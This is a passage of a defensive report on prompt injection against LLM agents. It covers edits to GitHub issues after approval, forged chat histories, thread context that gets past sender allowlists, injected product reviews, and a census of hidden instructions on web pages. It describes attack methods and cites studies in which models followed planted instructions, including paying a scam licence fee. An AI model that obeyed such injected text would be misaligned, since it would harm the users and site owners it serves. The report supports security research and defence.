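If someone edits a message after a person has read it but before a model does, the person and the model see different versions, as with cloaking. Neither version needs to contain hidden text, so a filter for hidden text would find nothing wrong with the edited one.

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) problem. Someone checks something, and a program later uses it as if it were unchanged. The problem is much older than LLMs, but it now also affects ordinary prose, because an agent may take its instructions from an issue or chat message that other people can edit.

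### A three-second gap

Many software projects let a coding agent work on GitHub issues. A maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, reads an issue, decides that it is safe, and starts the agent by assigning it the issue, adding a label or mentioning it in a comment. The agent fetches the text only after it starts. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that when GitHub's Copilot coding agent came out in May 2025, it read the issue about three seconds after being assigned to it. An attacker could edit the issue in that time, and the agent would then read text that the maintainer had not approved.

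| Time | Event | What the issue asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The maintainer reads the issue | A spelling correction |
| 10:05:00 | The maintainer assigns the issue to the agent | A spelling correction |
| 10:05:01 | The issue's author edits it | A spelling correction and a harmful change to the code |
| 10:05:03 | The agent fetches the issue | A spelling correction and a harmful change to the code |

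Three seconds is very short for a person, but a program that watches the issue can react in time.

The maintainer has already decided and has little reason to reread the issue. The agent receives only the later version, and nothing in the text shows that the maintainer approved a different one. Permission checks don't catch the change either. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes two checks that Anthropic's GitHub agent makes before it responds to an issue: whoever started the run must have permission to change the project's code and must be human. The maintainer in the example passes both, because neither check examines the text.

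BoostSecurity reported the Copilot flaw to GitHub on 3 June 2025 and learned the next day that someone else had already reported it. GitHub had fixed it by November.

### How Claude Code Action handles later edits

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's automation service. When someone mentions Claude in an issue or pull request, the Action collects the description and comments and puts them into the model's input.

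In August 2025 Anthropic's developers wrote a rule for Claude Code Action that leaves out every comment created or last edited after the comment or review that started the run was posted. According to Anthropic's release page, *Claude Code Action*, the rule is meant to prevent malicious edits to existing comments after Claude has been triggered.

The rule can remove useful comments. The development code by Bhat and murali (2025) drops an edited comment entirely and does not try to recover the earlier wording. If a contributor explains a bug on Monday and corrects a typo in the explanation just after a maintainer starts the agent on Tuesday, the agent does not receive the explanation.

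This early version could determine a trigger time only when a comment or review started the run. When a label, an assignment or a new issue started it, the software had no time to compare comments against and let them all through. The rule also did not cover the issue's description, which was a more valuable target than the comments. The same code instructs Claude to find its task in the description when an issue starts the run, and not to act on requests in other comments unless the triggering comment includes an instruction to do so. An edited description could therefore change the task, while an edited comment could only add to the background material, provided Claude followed those instructions.

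Anthropic extended the protection to issue descriptions in early 2026 by a different method. When an event starts a run, GitHub sends the Action a notification, called a webhook, that includes the issue description. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45* lists a change that makes the Action use this copy, so if someone then edits the issue, the agent still receives the description in its earlier wording. Pull request reviews seem to have taken longer to protect. Bhat and murali's change was meant to cover them, but podcast notes by OCDevel from June 2026 list the filtering of reviews and inline review comments as a new fix and recommend version 1.0.157.

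### Editing an issue that a trusted user wrote

Someone other than an issue's author may be able to edit it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could change an issue that a trusted user had written for Claude. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that an example workflow Anthropic published let anyone start a run that sorted new issues. A prompt injection could make that run leak a credential with permission to edit issues. The outsider could then wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for something, and edit the request before Claude fetched it. Claude would trust the new text because a trusted user had created the issue.

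Anthropic's *Security* page for the Action gives issue sorting as an example of a job with "extremely limited permissions". RyotaK objects that permission to write to issues also allows someone to edit or delete other people's issues. If a second, more powerful agent takes its tasks from those issues, anyone who can edit them can influence what it does. *Security* also advises maintainers to review the raw text of all outside contributions before Claude processes them. This can reveal hidden instructions, but it does not protect against an edit made after the review.

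RyotaK reported the faulty example workflow in January 2026, and several rounds of fixes came between February and April. He writes that the Action now ignores edits made after a run has been triggered, and that version 1.0.94 contains the fixes for the flaws he describes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him a total of $4,800.

The Hacker News reports that RyotaK demonstrated the takeover only in his own test projects, and that there is no public sign of anyone using it against Anthropic's. Attackers did exploit a similar workflow at Cline, which makes a coding assistant. In February 2026 they used an issue title containing injected instructions to steal a publishing credential, then released an unauthorised version of the software that stayed available for about eight hours. Cline's agent read new issues from strangers without anyone approving them first, so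 the attackers did not need to edit anything. Edits matter mainly for projects that do require approval, whose maintainers have the most reason to think they are safe.

### A cut-off tied to the wrong event

A cut-off protects an agent only if the software correctly identifies the event that started the run. In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt found that version 1.0.185 of Claude Code Action could pick the wrong event. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that when a maintainer started a run by labelling an issue, the Action first checked whether the person named in GitHub's notification was allowed to change the code. It then took the cut-off time from the latest event of the same kind in the issue's history, without checking that the same person had caused that event.

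A collaborator who could manage issues but not change code, and who was not allowed to start the agent, could therefore trigger a newer event that the Action treated as the maintainer's. This moved the cut-off forward, so a comment written after the maintainer's approval entered the model input as if it had been there before. Sood points out in *Claude Code Action Bug* that each control worked correctly by itself. The permission check approved the right person, and the comment filter applied the time it was given. The error arose between the two controls because the software did not keep track of where that time came from.

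CodeAnt tested this by changing one condition at a time. The Action left out the late comment when the history contained only the maintainer's event, or a later event of a different kind. It included the comment when the history contained a later event of the same kind from the collaborator. When the researchers required both events to come from the same person, the Action left out the comment again. Three repeated runs gave the same results.

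The maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest release approval from the discussion into a file, and the late comment supplied a false value but contained no command. In the test, the software wrote this value to the file and uploaded it to a copy of the project. The researchers used a local stand-in for the model, so the test does not show how often a real model would do the same. But a model that copied the value would be doing what the maintainer asked, so training it to resist injected commands would probably not help. Howard's two assistants solved the hidden algebra problem for much the same reason.

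Anthropic confirmed the finding on 13 August and rated it 7.5 out of 10. An attacker needed a particular kind of workflow, a role in the project, the right timing, and a task whose result depended on the added text, which kept the rating from being higher. Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fixed version by 24 August.

Jha recommends using a single event for the whole run, so that whoever passes the permission check also sets the cut-off. If the software has to search the history, it should accept only events from the same person and from before the job arrived, and it should stop if more than one event fits. Until a fix is available, projects can limit who may apply the label that starts Claude and have a person review Claude's changes before other programs use them.

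### Edited messages in Slack

When someone edits a message, Slack sends connected apps a separate event called *message_changed*. An app that checks who sent each new message has to repeat the check for edits, or people whose messages it would reject may be able to reach it by editing a message.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-v8cg-4474-49v8* (2026), a security advisory from 12 March, the messaging agent OpenClaw could add events about edited and deleted messages to its queue without checking that the sender was authorised. Events about channel membership and about thread replies shared with the whole channel had the same problem. The advisory rates the flaw as medium, at 5.4 out of 10, and recommends version 2026.2.26, which fixes it. It doesn't describe what the model received or report any attacks, so it shows that an outsider's edit could get past a check, but not that anyone controlled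 an agent this way.

The sender check also doesn't settle what an agent should do when someone it trusts edits a message it may already have acted on. If the agent ignores the edit, people who read the channel later will see a request that the agent never received. If it treats the edited message as a new request, it may do the job twice.

### What each remedy costs

An application can use a saved copy of the approved text, reject any message edited after approval, or ask for approval again. All three protect against late edits, but the first ignores an honest correction, the second rejects the whole message, and the third accepts the correction if it is approved.

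With a snapshot, the agent works from the earlier text even if someone has since corrected a mistake in it. If a user changes the version number in a bug report a minute after the run starts, the agent may fix the wrong version. The maintainer can start a new run, which takes some time and money but is usually safe.

Snapshots are easiest for code, because every commit, or saved version, has an identifier that always refers to the same content. NVIDIA adopted this approach in 2025 for a bot that copied outside contributions into a project for testing. Previously, a maintainer approved a contribution with a short comment, and the bot then copied the newest version. BoostSecurity showed that a contributor could replace the code after the approval but before the bot copied it, then restore the approved version immediately after, possibly before the maintainer's page refreshed. Maintainers now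 have to include the commit's identifier in the comment, which is more work, and they must approve every new version separately. BoostSecurity prefers GitHub's formal review function, which automatically records the version the reviewer was looking at.

A snapshot covers only the text the application supplies to the model. In one workflow RyotaK examined, the model received an issue number and used a tool to look up the issue. Such a tool fetches the current version unless it is also restricted to the snapshot.

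Rejecting later edits requires less storage, since the application only compares times. But it can lose more than a snapshot does, because even a small correction removes the whole comment. It also fails if the software has the wrong time or none. The Python project Jupyter added such a check to one of its automated jobs after a researcher reported the same problem, and that researcher approved the fix. In 2025, BoostSecurity discovered that the check looked for the time in the wrong place, found nothing, and let the job continue. GitHub Security Lab found that a deployment tool remained vulnerable to late changes from outside copies of a project, even though it compared the approval time with the code's time. A check that finds no valid time should stop the job, even though this will sometimes block harmless work.

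Of these remedies, only asking the maintainer to approve again allows a correction into the current run. It also interrupts the maintainer for even a changed comma, and people who receive many such requests may stop reading them. Showing only what has changed makes each request quicker to review. But the message can change again after the maintainer reads it unless the application ties the new approval to the exact text shown, which requires a snapshot anyway.

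BoostSecurity also recommends requiring a second approval before a job can use important credentials, whatever text started the job. By default, Claude Code Action puts its changes in a separate branch and leaves it to a person to open a pull request. The maintainer can then catch an unwanted code change, but can't stop a secret from leaking before the review, as happened in Guan's Copilot demonstration.

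For an agent that can change code or send data, the safest default is to use a snapshot of the message tied to the event that started the run, because a legitimate correction only requires another run. Snapshots are harder to use in long conversations, where the application may not have kept the original of every message and would need something like a signed history to show that nobody has altered them.

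## Earlier messages and forged conversation history

A snapshot preserves the wording of one message, but a conversation may contain hundreds, and an application usually resends many of them to the model with each new question. Anyone who can add to or alter these earlier messages can give the model a false history of the conversation, even if the newest message is exactly what the user typed.

### Why the application resends the conversation

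Most language models keep no memory between calls. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chat model only continues the text it receives. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel in Lisbon and then asks whether breakfast is included. The second question makes little sense alone, so the application sends the first question, the model's recommendation and the new question together.

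In most of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the model kept following planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. This is probably because the application resends the conversation history at every turn, so the model rereads any page the application has added to it.

The application has to store the conversation history somewhere. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found that some website chatbots kept it on a server belonging to the website or the chatbot company, while others left it with the model provider. Several kept it in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with every new message. In each case, the model receives the same kind of text and can't check whether it wrote a reply labelled "assistant".

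Developers who call a model through its API can supply any conversation history they like. They may do this to show the model sample answers, or to continue a conversation that began with a different model. A person typing into a chat window can normally only add a new message.

### Approved senders and everyone else in the thread

A group chat's history may be accurate but include messages from people the user did not mean to involve. The messaging agent OpenClaw lets its owner list approved senders and ignores requests from anyone else. But when an approved sender addressed the agent in a thread, OpenClaw also fetched the thread's earlier messages, or the message being quoted, to give the model context. In four chat apps, it did not check who had written these messages. Text that a stranger had posted in a thread could therefore enter the model's input when an approved sender addressed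 the agent there.

| Chat app | Text that bypassed the list | Published severity scores (out of 10) | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | First message and history of a thread | 5.4 and 2.3 | 2026.4.2 |
| Microsoft Teams | Thread history | 5.3 and 2.3 | 2026.3.31 |
| Feishu | Quoted messages and thread history | 5.4 and 5.3 | 2026.3.31 |
| Matrix | First message of a thread and replied-to messages | 6.5 | 2026.3.31 |

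These scores run from low to medium, and scores for the same flaw can differ between databases. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) gives the Slack flaw 5.4, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.2* gives it 2.3. The higher score for the Teams flaw comes from VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31*. The Feishu scores come from GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) and the Matrix score from Corgea's *OpenClaw*.

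The lower scores are easy to defend because a stranger could not start the agent and had to wait for an approved person to reply in the right thread. The model then had to act on the stranger's text, and the advisories do not report how often that would happen. The fuller Slack advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, describes the flaw as a bypass of sender controls on thread context, "not a direct channel-auth bypass".

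The Slack fix checks the author of each fetched message against the list of approved senders. OpenClaw has also added a setting that controls what the model may read, separate from the list of who may start the agent. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Groups* described this setting as planned, with different filtering in different apps. A later version lists nine apps that apply it. An owner can let the model read everything, only messages from approved senders, or those messages plus the one that an approved sender explicitly quotes.

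The default setting still lets in everything. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a report showing only that the model can read text from unapproved people is a "hardening finding", not a security bypass. This is hard to reconcile with the advisories, which treated the same behaviour as a flaw. An owner who wants the allowlist to cover context as well as commands should explicitly choose the stricter setting, even after installing the fixes.

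The default is permissive because an agent may need context from unapproved senders. If a customer asks a question in a thread and an approved employee replies "please answer this", an agent that reads only messages from approved senders never receives the question. Some assistants also depend on messages that aren't addressed to them. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* gives the example of two engineers, one with a theory about a bug and the other with evidence for it. Neither asks Claude for anything, but Claude can connect the two messages if it reads the whole channel.

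By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one continuing session so that its owner can switch between apps without starting over. If several people can message the agent, one person's messages become part of the history it uses to answer the others. Another setting gives each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's security audit recommends it when it detects more than one sender.

### Inventing a conversation in a single message

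Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a person limited to an ordinary chat window could make a model accept a conversation that never took place. They began with a genuine exchange, then sent a single user message containing an invented one, and asked the model to repeat its most recent reply. They counted the forgery as successful if the model repeated most of the words of the invented reply and not those of the real one.

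Forging conversation history often worked on models that included ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. It also made models more likely to produce material they would normally refuse, with success rates as high as 98% for GPT-3.5, 97% for Llama-2 and 86% for Llama-3. These are the study's headline results for models that have long been replaced, so they are a poor guide to current rates.

The explanation has held up better. Wei and colleagues found that an invented exchange did not need the genuine markers for message roles, because the models recognised a conversation from its meaning and general layout. Some providers reject user messages that contain these markers, but a filter for the markers alone would miss such an exchange. Ye and colleagues' later finding about style and role labels is consistent with this.

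### Chatbots that accept the visitor's record

On thousands of websites, a visitor could submit an invented conversation without disguising it as an ordinary message. Kaya and colleagues studied 17 chatbot plugins, which let site owners add a chatbot without building one. Seven were for WordPress sites and ten worked on any site. In a public archive of web pages from August 2024, they found these plugins on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474. In a check of 200 sites from the August 2024 list, 125 had chatbots that answered questions.

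The researchers installed each plugin on a test site and examined the traffic between browser and server. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier messages. Seven of the eight also let a visitor add a system message in the developer's name.

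The owner was unlikely to notice the forged messages because the affected plugins' dashboards did not show them. An owner reviewing the log saw a different conversation from the one the model had received. The representation gap therefore affected the owner but not the visitor, who knew what the model was receiving.

To test this on real sites, the researchers tried to obtain the hidden developer instructions of 300 chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking directly worked on 1%, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 sites. Many of these instructions were hardly secret, since 76% were small variations on public templates. The result is more worrying as a sign of how easily a forged message could override the owner's instructions.

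### How much the forged role matters

Kaya and colleagues then built a copy of such a chatbot, a sales assistant for water bottles, and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried to make the chatbot reveal its instructions, write computer code, or misuse a tool that posts notifications in Slack. The hostile text arrived as a system, assistant or ordinary user message. They also varied the developer's instructions, which set few limits, forbade unrelated tasks, or explicitly forbade coding. They ran each combination ten times.

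| Goal | Developer's instructions | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal instructions | Few limits | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal instructions | Unrelated tasks forbidden | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Reveal instructions | Coding also forbidden | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write code | Few limits | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Write code | Unrelated tasks forbidden | 62% | 38% | 0% |
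| Write code | Coding also forbidden | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Few limits | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Unrelated tasks forbidden | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Coding also forbidden | 60% | 71% | 37% |

The researchers conclude that forging a history makes unwanted behaviour three to eight times as likely. For unauthorised tasks such as coding, they report success rates of 25 to 100% when a plugin breaks the message roles and 0 to 25% when it preserves them. Some models fell outside these ranges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote the code, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote it every time in response to a plain user message when the instructions set few limits.

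The system-message column covers only the five OpenAI models, because Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, so it isn't directly comparable with the other columns. For the Slack tool, ordinary user messages succeeded in no more than 2% of trials on the OpenAI models, so their apparent advantage over forged system messages in the first row may come from the other models' results.

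Stricter instructions greatly reduced unwanted coding, but misuse of the tool through forged messages became more common as the instructions grew stricter. The instructions described what the chatbot should talk about. A separate text described when to use the tool, and that text remained as weak as before.

The percentages are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would do, because all these models are from 2024 and 2025 and the researchers chose the most effective wording after trials on some of them. The comparison between roles is more reliable, since the wording of the attack stayed nearly the same while its role label changed.

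### Customer reviews in the chatbot's context

A forged history affects only the session of the visitor who forged it, while instructions planted in a product review can reach every later customer who asks about the product. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect text from the owner's website to help the chatbot answer questions, and none of the 15 separated the owner's text from text that customers had posted.

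Kaya and colleagues examined 100 random shops that used the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 of those displayed the posts on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on these 36 shops about particular complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. So 13% of the shops were including text from strangers in the model's input. The true share may be higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss individual customers.

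Customers who ask the chatbot may never read the reviews, and most of the 15 plugins left the collected text out of their logs. Seven plugins gave this text the system role, and only one gave it the tool role, which has the least authority.

In the test chatbot, the researchers planted a review that told the model to search the web for a rival brand, then asked an innocent question about the product. When the application appended the collected text to the system message, the model searched for the rival and gave the customer links in 32 to 41% of trials, depending on the developer's instructions. When the application used the tool role instead, the rate was 6 to 13%. Putting tags around the text helped some models. Labeling the text correctly therefore makes the attack much less likely to succeed but does not reliably prevent it.

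### Two prototype defences and the vendors' replies

An application can prevent forged histories by storing the conversation history on its own server or with the model provider, or by signing genuine messages so that forged ones fail a check. These measures don't stop prompt injection through reviews, because the reviews are genuine website content. Kaya and colleagues therefore built two inexpensive defences for plugin developers.

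The first, UGCBuster, uses a language model to find the parts of a page that contain customers' text, based on signs such as usernames and dates. The owner can then leave those parts out. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections with one false positive, at about five cents a page. Leaving out reviews also prevents the chatbot from telling customers about problems other buyers reported, such as a leaky lid.

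The second defence uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. For the Slack tool, the rewritten instructions restrict the chatbot to the channel and topics the owner has chosen. Attack success fell by 40 to 75% when the researchers repeated their experiments. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that it is unclear how well either defence works against attackers who adapt to it. An application could also enforce the choice of channel in ordinary code, which a persuasive message would not affect.

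The researchers told the developers of all eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved its records to the server and strengthened its default instructions. This covered about half of the affected websites. The second most popular plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but still accepts the message. Its developer said that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, which makes the fix "a delicate balance". The other developers had not replied or had not fixed the problem when the paper appeared. The researchers also told the developers of the two most popular plugins about the reviews, and neither had acted.

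### Whose conversation it is

The developer's objection about workflows has some merit, because changing a conversation is not always an attack. Someone who runs a model on their own computer and rewrites its earlier replies deceives nobody. A writer might do this to take a story in another direction, or a developer to test how the model handles an unusual exchange.

A shop's visitor who forges the conversation history is using the shop's model account, its confidential instructions and perhaps its Slack channel. The visitor knows the history is false, but the shop's owner has not agreed to the forgery. Similarly, the users in Wei and colleagues' paper tampered only with their own conversations, but the rules they bypassed belonged to the model provider.

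In the OpenClaw flaws, by contrast, the messages were genuine but an outsider had written them, and the approved user might not have realised that the agent would read them. Checking the history for alterations would not have helped, because nobody had altered it. The agent also needed to check each author's permission, and it needs to repeat that check whenever someone edits a message.

An application can therefore let users edit their own questions and still protect everyone else, as long as it keeps the system messages and any record of the user's permissions where the user's browser can't change them.

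### Stored memory

Some applications save notes, summaries or whole transcripts and add parts of them to the model's input in later conversations. Users see the new conversation but rarely open the saved material. If that material contains a mistake or a planted instruction, the model may read it weeks after the original message has left the user's view.

Summaries make it harder to trace where a claim came from. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, the application condenses older parts of a conversation and keeps the summary beside the recent messages. An owner can limit how many recent messages the model receives. The limit does not delete stored messages, however, and summaries and quoted replies can still add older material. A stranger's claim might appear in a summary as fact, without the stranger's name.

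OpenClaw also saves transcripts as files on the owner's computer and can index them as memory. Its security guidance advises owners to restrict access to these files, because any program that can open them can read the conversations. The guidance treats anyone who can modify the application's stored files as a trusted operator. This assumption is reasonable on a personal computer with one user, but it offers no protection if another program on the same machine changes the agent's earlier messages.

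## How common hidden instructions are on the web and how often models follow them

Researchers who plant their own hidden instructions can show that models may follow them, but not how common such instructions are on the web. The most thorough count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who in April 2026 reported 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 web pages. They also tested how often 13 models followed a sample of these instructions.

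### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

The researchers worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a detection model over that many pages would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for known phrases. They collected typical wordings from research papers and published attacks, then varied the main words to catch close variants, ending up with 3,963 phrases. They also looked for similar phrases in Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet for servers and can find some that no web page links to.

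The search produced 31,206 matches, but about half were not injections, since tutorials, news articles and code samples often quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position, opened typical pages in a browser, and checked the rest one by one. They kept a match only if the text instructed an AI system and did not merely quote an instruction. But they accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before the page, because an ordinary header is unlikely to contain such a phrase.

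Only the Common Crawl results can show how common these instructions are, because the researchers queried the other two services only for matching servers. In Common Crawl, they found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

Even these numbers overstate how many people thought of planting instructions. The instructions fell into 363 templates, each a group of instructions that differed only in a few words, and 54 of the templates made up 95% of cases. The most frequent, a command to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story on a given subject, appeared on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. A third, a command to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the combined data. Most of these hosts must have come from Shodan and Censys.

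Site operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl data. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had contributed to a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments, forum posts and similar contributions accounted for only 220 instructions, about 2%. It is therefore uncommon for attackers to plant text on somebody else's page, at least among those who use familiar phrases.

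Most of the instructions had been online for some time. The Internet Archive held copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of the pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

### Where the instructions were

About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never show. HTTP headers held 7,887, more than half the total. Another 1,996 were in structured data, which describes a page to search engines. Comments held 675, and other metadata held 221, many of these in the fields that chat applications use for link previews.

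The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, which a visitor might or might not see. Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for any scripts to finish, and looked for each instruction in the DOM. They then checked its size, colour and position and whether anything covered it. Of the 4,608 instructions, 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible and 1,583 were no longer there. The pages for the remaining 86 would not load. Including instructions in places that browsers never show, 87% of all the instructions were not visible.

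Matching or low-contrast colours were the most common way to hide text, with 2,397 cases. The next most common methods were covering it with another element (1,860), placing it outside the visible part of the page (1,802), using a tiny font (1,358) and shrinking the element to a pixel or less (851). Only 281 cases used the settings that tell a browser not to display something, and 20 used full transparency. Cases often combined several methods, so these counts overlap.

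Some of this text may be readable. The researchers counted text as low-contrast if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the accessibility guidelines' minimum for ordinary text. That would include grey letters that strain the eyes as well as white letters on white. Visitors may also be able to scroll to some of the text outside the visible part of the page.

A large share of these instructions are in headers, so the count is less alarming than it looks. An application that passes only a page's text to the model discards the headers and any instructions in them.

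### What the authors wanted

The researchers sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction could have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Researchers' label | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Promote a product, page or person | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | Offensive | 13 | 10 |
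| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Underspecified | 2,632 | 121 |

The attacks that worry security researchers most were very rare. Thirteen instructions were requests for secrets, and 157 contained commands meant for a computer or database. The promotional instructions included 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to advance a job candidate.

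The labels "offensive" and "defensive" do not separate the instructions cleanly. In one instruction, the writer demands random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. This spoils the model's output, but the writer seems to want scrapers to leave the site alone. Site operators wrote most of the instructions, and crawlers and scrapers were the main targets, so much of the "offensive" group may be protest or self-defence.

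Other defensive instructions are tests to detect AI-written responses. For example, a job advertisement may tell AI systems to begin any application by admitting that a bot wrote it, and tell human readers to ignore the rule. ICML used the same idea to catch reviewers who used AI. The 2,499 tests of this kind were in application forms, forums, support chats and sign-up pages. Another 598 instructions were honeypots, which prompt the model to do something that reveals it, such as requesting a particular web address.

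Google scanned the same archive and found site owners with friendlier purposes. Some asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Others wanted AI systems to go away, and one tried to lure them to a page that sends text endlessly, so it never finishes loading. To protect its readers, the security company Palo Alto Networks put a visible note near the top of *Fooling AI Agents*, by its research group Unit 42, telling AI agents to treat the attacks it describes as educational and not to follow them.

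Site owners can use a standard file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but AI agents do not consistently follow it. Given the number of defensive injections, Khodayari and colleagues think site owners need better machine-readable rules that they can enforce. A prompt injection is a poor substitute because the weakest systems are the most likely to follow it. It may also spoil a summary for a reader who did not intend to copy anything.

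### How often models obeyed

For the compliance experiment, the researchers removed duplicates and drew 100 instructions at random, with one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages and gave each model every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. They read every reply to see whether the model followed the injected instruction and whether it pointed the instruction out.

| Format | What the model received | Attack success rate | Runs that ended in an error | Success rate without the errors |
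|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with all HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and scripts | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | The page's code and the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The last column is a simple recalculation from the two before it.

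Models followed hidden instructions most often when they received plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to the loss of HTML markup, which can show a model that an instruction is in a comment or in an element styled to be invisible. This is plausible, but the experiment did not separate this effect from other differences between the formats. For example, an instruction makes up a smaller part of a long HTML file than of a short text, and a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text.

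Errors complicate the comparison because many HTML and raw responses were too long for the model to process. These runs count as unsuccessful attacks even though the model didn't resist the instruction. Leaving them out barely changes the rates, but this correction is imperfect because the small models followed instructions most often and also had errors most often. The two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, are a better guide because only 3.9% of their runs ended in an error. They too followed almost no instructions outside plain text. Structure therefore seems to reduce how often models follow hidden instructions, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

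The plain-text rate may understate how often models follow an instruction they have read. Text in an HTTP header appears only in the raw response, so some plain-text runs may have contained no instruction.

The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the instructions most often, in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of runs with plain text. Across all runs, the rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for the two proprietary models.

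The proprietary models also pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. But in six runs across the experiment, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. For example, models switched to German or produced the requested output next to a warning about the page. As with the notes in Howard's quiz test, a warning helps only if someone reads it before another program uses the output.

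### What the count leaves out

The figure of 15,387 is a minimum. A search for known phrases misses most instructions in other languages, disguised wording, text inside images, and anything that steers a model without an obvious command. It also misses pages behind a login and cloaked pages, although Chen and colleagues later found very few cloaked pages on popular sites.

The search method also affects which kinds of instructions were collected. According to the study, 99% of them told the model to abandon its current task. This is partly because many of the search phrases were commands of that kind. Ye and colleagues suspected that models resist injected commands mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and these commands are the most familiar. The count would miss an attacker who avoided the stock phrases, and that attacker might have more success with the models.

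The experiment tested only summarising, and the models had no tools. The researchers measured whether an instruction changed the text a model wrote, not whether it would have changed later actions. A complete agent might have better safeguards, or it might do more damage.

### What Google and the security companies saw

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. It then used Gemini to classify the purpose of the text and had people check the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or efforts to keep AI systems away. The few that tried to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

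Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers, so this could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Like Khodayari and colleagues, Google could not see the major social networks. It did not report whether any of the instructions had worked.

Unit 42's March 2026 report, based on detections by Palo Alto Networks' own security systems, examines one page in detail and describes 12 other cases more briefly. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injected instructions, hidden in many ways, that told an AI ad checker to approve the page. Other pages tried to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan.

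Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of the injections it detected were in visible text. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, only about 3% of the instructions outside HTTP headers were confirmed as visible. The two groups collected pages, and probably judged visibility, in different ways. Unit 42 counts text in a page footer as visible even though few visitors read that far down. It also gives percentages without page counts, which makes the two sets of results hard to reconcile.

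Unit 42 describes the technique as "actively weaponized". It found evidence of attempts, but knew of no confirmed case in which an injection had fooled a deployed advertisement checker.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, tested live scams on models. The first scam was a website posing as the documentation for a Python library. It used hidden text and structured data to tell AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four of the models paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama.

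That is 15% of the models, much higher than the rates in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment. The figures are not directly comparable, because Zscaler counted models and did not report how many times it ran each one. But the scam's request was also more believable. It presented the payment as a step towards finishing the user's coding task, whereas most of the instructions on the open web told the model to drop its task and do something absurd.

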